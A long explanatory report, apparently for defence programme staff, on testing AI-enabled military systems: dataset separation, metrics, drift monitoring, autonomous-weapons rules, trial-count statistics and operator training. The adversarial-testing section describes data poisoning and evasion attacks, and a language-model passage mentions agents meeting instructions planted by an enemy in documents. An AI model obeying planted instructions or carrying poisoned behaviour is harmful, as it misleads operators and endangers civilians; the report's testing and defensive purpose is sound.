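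Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, so the manual requires them to define the full range of conditions, collect evidence, and give a rationale for expecting the system to perform across that range. The rationale deserves close reading because it covers the untested conditions. The test strategy must also include model cards and data cards, which describe the intended uses and weaknesses of the model and its datasets.

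### Risk assessment

The manual bases the scope of testing on two linked assessments. One covers the risks to the mission, and the other covers how much testing the risk justifies. Both depend on how people will use the output. A false alarm from the truck detector slightly distorts a statistic if analysts are counting vehicles for a weekly report, but it could kill civilians if a targeting team is using the detector to propose strikes. Targeting therefore needs more trials, harder cases and a closer look at whether operators catch the detector's mistakes.

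Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors and decide when changes in the risk or the programme require a new test readiness review. For example, the risk changes when a unit starts using software tested for counting trucks to propose strikes, even if the code stays the same. The number of trials depends on statistics as well as risk.

### The four datasets

The manual divides a programme's data into four sets and specifies who may use each.

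| Dataset | Purpose | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Choosing settings while the model is still learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring the trained model's capabilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance on new data | Testers, with a trusted agent who helps maintain the data |

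Developers and testers share the third set so that they evaluate the model in the same way. The independent test set stays hidden from developers and shares no examples with the other three. It must represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. It should also include conditions both present in and absent from the training data. The examples may be real, synthetic or both.

When data leak between the training and test sets, the model's scores rise without the model improving. This can easily happen by accident with drone video. One second of video contains dozens of nearly identical frames, so a developer who shuffles all the frames before dividing them will put the same truck, on the same road, into both sets. The model can then score well by recognising the scene. Banning shared examples may not prevent this, because two successive frames are technically different images. Testers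 can avoid the problem by assigning each flight, place or date entirely to one set.

Information from the test set can also leak into development more slowly, through repeated testing. If a team tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that version's lead is luck, and the test set has in effect become a second validation set. Testers can't easily prevent this when developers hold the data, so the final evaluation needs to use the independent test set.

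The independent set can also leak, usually through feedback. Testers who find that the model misses trucks under nets at dusk have to tell the developers, but they can describe the weakness without sharing the images. If they share the images, they need new ones for the next round. The manual also says that model testing may include growing the independent set, and that requirements and test plans should define that growth.

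If the same simulator produced both the training and the test images, the model may have learned how that simulator draws trucks rather than what real trucks look like. The manual requires test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, and a reviewer should also ask where the synthetic images came from.

Building an independent test set requires flights, labelling and secure storage, so a late programme may be tempted to hold back a tenth of the developer's own data instead. Those images are new to the model, but they come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training data. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. A held-back tenth may differ too little from the training data and match the operational environment poorly.

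### Model tests

The test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, and recall is the share of real targets it detects.

Imagine a test with 10,000 images, of which 100 show a missile launcher.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
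| Model reports a launcher | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Model reports nothing | 10 | 9,590 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model is right on 9,680 of 10,000 images, so its accuracy is 96.8%. It detects 90 of the 100 images that contain a launcher, so its recall is 90%. But only 90 of its 400 detections are real, so its precision is 22.5%, and an analyst who trusted each alert would be wrong more than three times out of four. Accuracy is high despite these false alarms because most images contain no launcher and are easy to get right. A useless model that never reported a launcher would have a higher accuracy, 99%.

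Precision also depends on how common the target is. If testers gave the same model 100 images with launchers and 100 without, they could expect 90 correct detections and about three false alarms, for a precision of roughly 97%, even though the model had not improved. A vendor that honestly reports precision on a balanced dataset may still mislead a unit that searches hundreds of miles of empty road. Testers can guard against this by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculating precision for the number of targets a unit is likely to meet.

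Raising the confidence threshold for reporting a launcher usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. Many false alarms might be acceptable in a search that only directs analysts to images, but not in a tool that proposes strikes. Test reports therefore need to state the threshold. They should also break the results down by condition, since an overall recall of 90% could combine 97% in summer with 40% in snow. A single score, such as the 60% reported for Maven in 2024, does not show which errors the system made or where.

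The manual also lists several ways to find faults that testing on a fixed dataset would miss. In combinatorial testing, testers work systematically through combinations of conditions, such as snow with a low sun and a damaged camera. Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares similar systems and treats any disagreement as a possible fault, which is useful when nobody has labelled the images. Because training involves chance, testers may also need to compare models from several training runs to see how much they vary.

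The manual says that operational and live-fire testing of the model by itself "may include" its list of activities, but that testing of the model inside the complete system "must include" the corresponding list. Programme staff under pressure could read the first list as optional. If they skipped those activities and the complete system then failed, testers would have trouble telling whether the model or something around it caused the failure.

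### Tests of the integrated system

A model that passes every test on a developer's computers can still fail on a vehicle. Engineers often compress a model to fit smaller hardware, or convert it to another format, and either step can change its results. The manual requires testers to consider these effects and to test the model on the hardware and software that units will use, or in a suitable simulation.

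Military systems often chain several models. One might find an object, a second classify it and a third track it. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Their errors may well be related, for example because all three perform poorly in fog, so testers have to measure the whole chain as well as each model. The manual requires the test strategy to consider each model and their combined results.

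Testers must also look at the people using the system. The manual's measures include how well users can predict what the system will do, how heavy their workload is, and whether they notice and react when the system leaves the conditions it can handle. These tests need trained operators and realistic tasks.

For situations too rare or dangerous to stage, the manual allows a mixture of live equipment, simulators with human operators and fully simulated forces. A test team might fly one real drone and simulate thirty more around it. Simulation saves time only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough. The Department of Defense requires programmes to check and formally accept simulators before relying on them, and a team that builds its simulator late may have no time for that check.

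### Adversarial tests

An enemy will try to make the system fail. The manual requires survivability testing to include techniques designed to defeat AI, and names four.

- Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test a model. An enemy might slip images into a public collection so that the model learns to label a certain truck as a bus.
- Evasion means deceiving a finished model, for instance with a paint pattern that hides a vehicle from it.
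- Interrogation means querying a system to learn how it responds, perhaps to find out which disguises work.
- Extraction means pulling information out of it, which could include sensitive details from the training data.

The tests require different kinds of access. A team can test evasion with a few vehicles and some paint, but to look for poisoned data it must examine the training set and its sources. The manual therefore tells programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. If a commercial vendor holds these, access depends on the contract.

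The manual also requires testers to consider the wider set of targets that AI gives an attacker, including the data, the model and the sensors. A conventional cybersecurity test might confirm that nobody can break into the network, but it would not reveal that a sheet of patterned cloth hides a tank from the system.

### Monitoring after fielding

A test plan has to extend past the release date because the data a model receives in the field changes. When an enemy changes its camouflage, or a unit moves from desert to forest, the new images no longer resemble the old ones. The manual requires test organisations to enable timely detection of this change, called data drift, and the test strategy must include a monitoring plan that identifies changes that call for more tests.

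Software can detect drift, such as this week's images being darker than last month's, but measuring its effect on the model's accuracy requires correct labels, which nobody in the field has. One solution is for analysts to label a small random sample of images every week. The sample must include images in which the model found nothing, because the model may have missed targets in them.

Programme managers must set the criteria that trigger further testing. A useful trigger might be recall below 85% in the weekly sample, with a named person who acts on it. Under the manual, test organisations should also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and switching to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers should try the switch before release, because a unit that discovers a fault during an operation needs the older version to work at once.

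The plan must also state when, how and how often developers will retrain the model, and which regression tests they will run each time. It must track versions of the data and the model so testers know which results still apply.

### Language models and agents

The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It excludes generative AI and also reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a series of choices to reach a goal, such as outmanoeuvring another drone. Oddly, it still lists hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that language models produce, among the problems that test plans must account for.

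The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) has a similar gap. It leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future releases. CDAO has worked on a separate toolkit for generative AI, but it is guidance and does not substitute for the procedures the manual lacks.

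NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, may eventually fill the gap. In it, the White House ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September, and standard test methods and a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance by 3 October. Agencies may classify the test methods, so a programme might be subject to methods that outsiders can't read. Programme managers should ask their test agency what is now in force.

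The exclusion applies only to the detailed AI procedures. The parent instruction covers the department's systems generally, and its statement of scope has no exception for generative AI. A language model bought as part of such a system therefore still falls under the general rules on realistic conditions and trained operators.

Much of the manual's approach also applies to a model that summarises intelligence reports. Testers could set aside reports that the vendor has never seen and ask analysts to list the facts that a good summary must contain. The share of those facts that appears in the summary works like recall, and the share of the summary's statements that the reports support works like precision. Both measures require human judgment, and analysts may disagree about which facts matter, so the plan should have more than one person score each summary.

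The four datasets are harder to keep separate when the model is commercial, because vendors train on vast collections of text and seldom disclose all of it. Testers therefore can't show that a public document wasn't in the training data. They need unpublished material, and they have to run the tests where the vendor can't keep a copy of it.

Testers have to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as score its text, because an agent can take several reasonable steps and still do something harmful at the end. The tests have to cover what the agent does when a tool fails or when a document contains instructions planted by an enemy. Testers can run them on a sealed copy of the network without risk to real operations.

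### Binding rules and guidance

Programme offices and test agencies must follow the procedures in the instruction and the manual. For systems on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must approve any exception to the manual. The guidebook gives government test teams non-binding advice that reflects the test community's current consensus.

The guidebook nevertheless covers work that the manual largely leaves to others. It brings testers in during research and prototyping, before a formal programme exists, so they can help write testable requirements. It also calls for them to inform the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system. If an early test shows that a detector fails above 3,000 metres, commanders can plan lower flights or the developers can change the sensor, and either is cheaper before production.

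The guidebook says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent changes to a system make it even harder to draw general conclusions from a particular set of tests.

One response in the guidebook is formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. For example, engineers might prove that a drone's control software never commands a turn beyond a safe angle. They can't prove that a camera model will recognise every truck, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of how a truck looks. The guidebook also includes runtime assurance, in which a simpler, better understood component monitors the AI and takes over if the AI crosses a set limit. This protects against dangerous actions that engineers can define in advance, but it does little about a label that is plausible and wrong.

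CDAO's test strategy frameworks are also guidance. They divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration with other systems, its integration with people, and operational testing. The guidebook has a section on the frameworks and summarises recommended actions for integration with people. A small project office can use the four areas to check its plan quickly for omissions. For example, a plan may contain many model scores but nothing about operators.

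Projects may not follow guidance that has little force. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) cites GAO's October 2026 review, in which officials say the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always adhere closely to its own AI guidelines. CDAO tracked completed tasks in its Responsible AI plan but had no metrics for whether projects were putting Responsible AI into practice, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), from a blog that also draws on GAO's review. A programme that wants to make the guidebook or the frameworks compulsory can write the relevant parts into its contract and approved test strategy.

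### Extra requirements for autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are subject to further rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It replaced a November 2012 version, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two. They can complete an attack themselves, but a person watches and can stop them.

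The directive requires autonomous weapons to go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard without a precise definition. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy at all under the earlier version.

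Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. The directive sets out its testing requirements separately, so a waiver does not by itself cancel the tests, but it does remove the review in which senior officials would have asked for the results before the weapon reached a unit.

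Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since addressed notification of waivers under the directive in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on policy as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator made the final decision to attack. If only a software setting separates the two modes, testers should find out who can change it and how the weapon behaves afterwards, because testing the supervised mode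 alone gives little evidence about the autonomous one.

Just Security also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers each tank that the drones then hunt down. A test team could stage this case with a few vehicles to see whether the drones break off, prompt the operator for a decision or attack whatever they find.

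The directive's text may have changed. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. Within a week of that order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version compressed testing or limited human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. News coverage since then has not reported a new version, but the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so a programme should confirm which text applies before it finalises its plan.

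Congress could also put the main requirements into law so that a new edition of the directive could not remove them. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would codify the review process and set test criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require DOT&E to ensure that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

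## Deciding how much testing is enough when time is short

A test team with 30 days can't complete a full test plan, so it has to decide which claims about the system matter most and how many trials each claim needs. The team can use statistics to calculate the number of trials, which is often larger than programme managers expect.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a unit needs a system that fails in fewer than 1% of uses, and testers run it 100 times without a failure. That result is weak evidence that the system meets the requirement, because a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass 100 trials without a failure about 37% of the time. The testers need enough trials that an inadequate system would probably fail at least once.

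If the failure rate is p, the chance of success in one trial is 1 − p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, as long as the trials are independent. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass no more than 5% of the time. They therefore need (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

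n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, the result is 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The free Python package `reliability` returns the same figure for 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good estimate without a calculator.

If the team wants to allow one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. The condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05, and the required number of trials rises by more than half.

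| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473, passing the system if there are no more failures. The extension gives an inadequate system a second chance to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

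Reliability and confidence are easy to confuse because both are percentages. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), an Army Research Laboratory guide for statisticians, describes a client who wants 90% confidence in 95% reliability. It gives the answer as 29 trials with no failure or 46 with one, but those numbers support 95% confidence in 90% reliability. The client's request needs 45 trials with no failure or 77 with one, and 29 trials with no failure would give only about 77% confidence. A reviewer can catch such errors by putting the numbers back into the binomial formula.

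### What 30 days can show

The January strategy allows 30 days for deploying a new commercial model. A team that runs 20 trials a day for those 30 days completes 600 trials. If none fails, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 0.5%.

If the team spreads the trials evenly over ten operating conditions, such as clear daylight, dusk, smoke and snow, each condition gets 60. Sixty trials without a failure support an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate in that condition. If the commander wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, each limit rises to about 8.4%. To show a failure rate below 1% in every condition, the team would need 2,990 failure-free trials, which would take 150 days at the same pace.

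The overall figure can hide a dangerous weakness. A detector that never fails in nine of the conditions but fails 4% of the time in snow has an average failure rate of 0.4% across the test, so the claim of less than 0.5% is true. It also has about a 9% chance of completing all 60 snow trials without a failure. A unit using it in snow would then face ten times the average failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that the system never fails during testing. If it fails on day 20 and the developers retrain it overnight, the earlier trials tested a model that the unit will never use. The remaining 200 trials can support a limit of only 1.5%. A team under pressure may be tempted to dismiss the failure as a fluke and keep adding to the original trial count.

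### Why 600 trials may be worth far fewer

These figures assume independent trials, in which one result doesn't help predict the next. But 20 trials on the same day often share a road, a camera, a crew and the weather. If the detector works in that day's light, it will probably succeed in most of that day's trials, so the team learns less from the last trial than from the first.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for grouped results like these by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, 600 trials count as about 125 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. The team can recover some of the loss by running a few trials in each of several places every day, although travel between them takes time.

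In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied correlated test results in software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Failures can cluster because the software's surroundings keep producing inputs it handles badly, as when a car enters a stretch of difficult road. An early error may also corrupt the software's internal state and make later errors more likely. Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though in some cases the assumption does no harm.

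They also found that a clean test sometimes gives less confidence than a test with some failures. A perfect run may mean that the trials were all alike. A few isolated failures among many successes suggest that the test covered more varied conditions.

Trials must also resemble the system's real use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses the example of software that recognises stop signs in Germany. The statistical limit on its failures holds only if the test images represent German streets and nobody uses the software anywhere else. If the software is also used elsewhere, its overall failure rate is an average of the rates inside and outside the intended conditions, weighted by how often it is used in each.

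Suppose a detector fails 0.5% of the time in the conditions that testers covered and 30% of the time elsewhere. If 5% of its use falls outside the tested conditions, its overall failure rate is about 2%, four times the rate the unit would expect from the test. More trials in the original conditions would not reveal this.

### Choosing what to test first

With so few trials available, the team should rank possible failures by how much harm they would do and how likely they are. The Department of Defense's AI test manual already requires an assessment of mission risk, which is a good starting point. For a truck detector that helps a targeting team, the ranking might look like this.

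| Possible failure | Harm | Likelihood | Use of the 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a bus as a military truck at dusk | Civilian deaths | Unknown, because the training data contain few dusk images | Test first and give it the most trials |
| Keeps an old label on the screen after the video link drops | Strike on the wrong place | High under jamming | Test early, with operators |
| Misses a truck under a camouflage net | Lost target | High | Test enough to tell the unit how often to expect it |
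| Confuses two types of military truck | Low | High | Rely on the developer's results |
| Any serious error in snow | Civilian deaths | Unknown | Leave untested and prohibit use in snow |

A team that doesn't know how likely a severe failure is should treat it as likely until there is evidence that it isn't. Ranking failures by multiplying scores for harm and likelihood can put a rare disaster below a frequent nuisance, so severe failures should stay near the top of the ranking whatever their score.

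Testing the worst conditions first can save a great deal of time, because a few failures are enough to rule out a low failure rate, while supporting one takes hundreds of clean trials. If the detector labels three buses as military trucks in its first ten dusk trials, the team can stop and send it back on the first day. The developers then have four weeks to work on the fault, rather than the two days they would have if it emerged on day 28.

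Simulation can help the team find these conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes a method that runs a few simulated cases, builds a statistical estimate of where failures lie, and uses it to choose the next cases. The method then estimates the overall failure rate, correcting for having searched the dangerous areas more heavily. In trials that included a neural network that detects runways, it was more accurate with orders of magnitude fewer samples. The paper reports that the method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The estimate still depends on how closely the simulator matches reality and how well the team knows which conditions are common.

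The team should also save some trials for ordinary cases chosen at random. AI systems sometimes fail on inputs that look easy to people, so a system that does well in fog may still fail in sunshine. The team has to report results for the two groups separately, because hand-picked hard cases give a misleading estimate of the failure rate in everyday use.

The fielding decision should state whatever remains untested as a limit on use. For example, it should say "Do not use this system to propose strikes when snow covers the ground" rather than "Performance in snow is unknown", which leaves each commander to guess what to do. The decision should also name who can lift the limit and what evidence they need, or units may drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If the missing test was a formal requirement, the programme also needs a waiver.

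Software can help enforce such limits. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends that AI systems alert operators when they receive information unlike their training data. The board, an independent adviser to the Secretary of Defense, considers these alerts especially important for systems that must learn rapidly or in real time. Alerts can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, so they can't replace the written limit.

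### What readiness levels leave out

Programmes often summarise the maturity of a technology with a single number, its technology readiness level. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operations. Level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 in one successful demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Under the zero-failure rule, even three successful demonstrations can't rule out a failure rate of 60%.

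Browne and Bailey propose five additional criteria, each with a minimum standard that a system must meet before deployment.

- Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence means that test results support trust in the system, including under stress and with people using it.
- Governance covers oversight, version control, monitoring and a way to shut the system down.
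- Data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness covers operators' training, procedures and understanding of the system's limits.

The framework would stop a programme from using a good score in one area to hide a gap in another. But someone still has to set the minimum standards, and Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough depends partly on values. They also accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions or test cases, which can slow deployment. A programme with 30 days could use the five criteria as a checklist, but if the criteria aren't backed by numbers, they could become as superficial as the single readiness level.

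### Saving time without losing the evidence

A programme can save the most time before testing begins. In its December 2025 report criticising the Pentagon's test policies, GAO also looked at eight weapon programmes. Officials from nearly half of them said they had not sought testers' advice while developing their acquisition strategies. Without that advice, contracts can leave out things testers need. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get a contractor's data and models, far longer than the test in the 30-day example.

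Navy testers told GAO that programme managers have little incentive to contact them early, because many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers there had traditionally withheld their findings until someone signed the final report, so developers waited to hear about faults that the testers already knew about. A daily call between testers and developers would prevent this delay with little effort.

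GAO's sample covered weapons in general rather than AI. The Pentagon and the Navy objected that a draft had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that emerged late. GAO's evidence about contracts still applies to AI, since a vendor's model and data can be at least as hard to obtain as an aircraft maker's data. Early advice from testers can't replace the trials, and testers who helped shape a design may be reluctant to fault it, so someone else should judge the final results.

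Automated regression tests save time after each update. Once a team has a set of cases with known answers, a computer can rerun them overnight and list every case the system used to get right and now gets wrong. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for such tests whenever a unit retrains a model in the field.

How much of the testing is automated should depend on how fast the system has to change. The Defense Science Board gives three examples. A model that recognises major enemy vehicles changes rarely, so testers can check each version themselves. Equipment that counters roadside bombs may need an update within days or hours, so most of the testing has to be automated, with a tester reviewing the results. An electronic-warfare system may have to adapt faster than people can react, so testers need to check the limits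 on its inputs and outputs before it is deployed, because they won't be able to check each change.

Regression tests show whether a system still passes the cases it passed before. They can't reveal weaknesses in conditions the test set leaves out, and passing the same cases again doesn't restore the statistical evidence from 600 fresh trials. They also tend to cover one system at a time. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes an experiment in the Navy's Project Overmatch in which remote updates delivered a new capability to users quickly, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale was complex and slow.

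Simulation lets a team run far more trials than it could on a test range. The Army has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and officials told GAO that these let them repeat a test many more times and vary the weather at will. But 10,000 successful trials in a simulator show only how the system performs in simulation. To show that the results hold for the real system, the team has to run some of the same scenarios live and check that the results match, including the failures.

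The F-35 fighter shows how long it can take to build a trustworthy simulator. Schmidt and colleagues recount that the developers of its Joint Simulation Environment underestimated the work and abandoned their first design. The second version succeeded, and allowed tests that would have been too dangerous or expensive on an open range. By then, manufacturers had already built more than 1,000 aircraft, so faults that emerged in the final tests cost more to correct. A programme with only a month for testing can't expect to build its own simulator, but it can use one that others have already validated.

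Staged release reduces the harm that an undiscovered fault can do. In the first stage, the truck detector might run in the background while testers compare its labels with the analysts' decisions and nobody acts on the labels. Next, one unit could use it to direct analysts to images, with a person checking every label. A targeting team would use it only after that. Each stage needs a set number of uses and a pass mark; otherwise it will end on its scheduled date regardless of the results. Testers can't learn from the background stage how people behave once they depend on the system, so the later stages still need operators and close observation.

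Programmes also need a way to collect what those operators learn. GAO recommended formal agreements for regular user feedback throughout testing. The Navy rejected the recommendation, saying its policy already called for working with fleet operators. GAO replied that general collaboration did not replace an agreed process.

Once the system is in service, the programme depends on its weekly sample of checked outputs to catch errors and on its rule for returning to an earlier version to correct them. If analysts check 50 outputs a week and the system fails on 1% of outputs, they will see no failures in about 60% of weeks. Monitoring is therefore slow to detect rare errors, and returning to an earlier version can't undo a strike that has already happened.

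### Testing language models for consistency

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Small changes in wording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Testing each question only once misses both problems.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in November 2026. The Google researchers wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering letters, and prepared four versions of each. The versions differed in names, clause order or image details but tested the same skill. The team gave all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each.

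The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged about 86%. The gap between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points below it when all 16 answers had to be correct.

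Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 99% of the time has an 85% chance of being right 16 times in a row. The benchmark also exaggerates everyday failure rates, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It is still useful to military testers because it shows what a single try at each question can miss. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

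Kelly and colleagues also found that failing one version of a task only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a task, it usually failed just one of the four versions. A tester who repeats a single wording 100 times could therefore miss a failure that a small change would expose.

For the headquarters that wants summaries of intelligence reports, a test might use 100 unpublished reports, four ways of phrasing the request and five runs of each phrasing. That makes 2,000 summaries, 20 for each report. If the team counts a report as a failure when any of its summaries contains a serious error, and no report fails, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of similar reports would fail the same test. The 3% comes from dividing 3 by the 100 reports. Dividing by the 2,000 summaries would give a figure that is far too low, because summaries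 of the same report are not independent.

The team must also test the model with the settings that the unit will use. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the 16-answer standard on 68% of tasks at its highest setting and on 35% at a low one. A headquarters that tested the model at the highest setting and then switched to a lower one to save time would know little about how reliable its summaries were.

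After an update, the team should repeat the test with some new reports added, and compare individual results as well as the total. A model that scores 95 out of 100 both before and after an update may have corrected five errors and introduced five new ones, possibly on more important reports. Updates can also arrive without the user asking for them. While Google's researchers were preparing their study, Gemini 3.5 Flash went out of service and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A military user in that position would be getting answers from a model it had not tested.

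### The battlefield as the test

Some advocates of rapid fielding argue that combat is the only test that counts. No range can fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to win, and a long test may produce a system designed to beat last year's jamming. In the best-known example, Ukrainian drone makers work closely with front-line units and change radios and software as Russian forces change their methods.

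Ukraine has also turned this practice into formal schemes. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. The companies send equipment and train Ukrainian operators online, and the units report on how the equipment performed. In another scheme, units upload videos of their strikes and earn points for verified hits. They can exchange these points for drones and other equipment.

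Developers can learn whether a drone survives jamming within days of fielding it, while a range test might take months to arrange. For a country under invasion, the alternative to a poorly tested drone may be no drone. Even an untested system can be safer for soldiers who would otherwise have to do the job themselves.

However, those soldiers and nearby civilians bear the harm while developers learn. Schmidt and colleagues mention troops who discovered too late that an AI guidance system failed under jamming. Such a failure can leave a unit in combat without the protection it was counting on, whereas in a trial it would have wasted only a drone and an afternoon.

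Combat also makes failure rates hard to measure. A thousand videos of successful strikes can't give a failure rate unless someone also counts the launches that missed, crashed or never found a target. Units that earn points for hits have less reason to upload their misses. Some errors are invisible to the operator, as when a drone labels a civilian vehicle as military and destroys it. Even an accurate failure rate may not apply elsewhere, because success over Ukrainian farmland against Russian jamming is limited evidence of how a system would perform in a war at sea against another enemy.

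A unit can make combat use far more informative by recording the conditions and outcome of every launch and having someone outside the unit check a sample of the videos. The unit would then have the numbers that the zero-failure rule requires, although the enemy and the weather would determine the conditions. This data could reasonably replace a late trial of whether a drone reaches its target under jamming. Combat use would be a poor way to find out whether the drone can tell a bus from a military truck, since each failure could kill the passengers.

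## Training operators and testing them with the system

An operator can catch a model's mistake, miss it, or overrule the model when it is right. The number of mistakes that lead to a strike depends on the operator as much as on the model, so testers have to measure the two together.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The operators catch 80 of the wrong ones and approve the other 20. The developers then halve the model's errors to 50. The operators now rarely see a mistake, so they pay less attention and catch only 10. They approve 40 wrong targets, twice as many as before, even though a test of the model alone would have shown only an improvement.

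The Maven accuracy figures from 2024 also lack a score for analysts using the software, which is how units work. They give one score for the software and another for human analysts.

### Why training is easy to cut

Instructors can't finish a course until they have had time with the software to learn its faults, choose examples and write procedures. If the model arrives on day 20 of a 30-day schedule, they have ten days to do all this and train every shift. The software can go live before operators are trained, because an untrained person can still press "approve". Kane and Chaudhry say the department is short of operators who can catch a fluent model's fabrications.

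Written procedures are also easy to postpone. They set out which sources an operator should check, how long to spend and when to refuse. Without them, each shift invents its own rules. But bad procedures can be worse than none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) points out that procedures may instruct staff to trust a model more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the senior people who set the procedures, and retraining the operator won't correct it.

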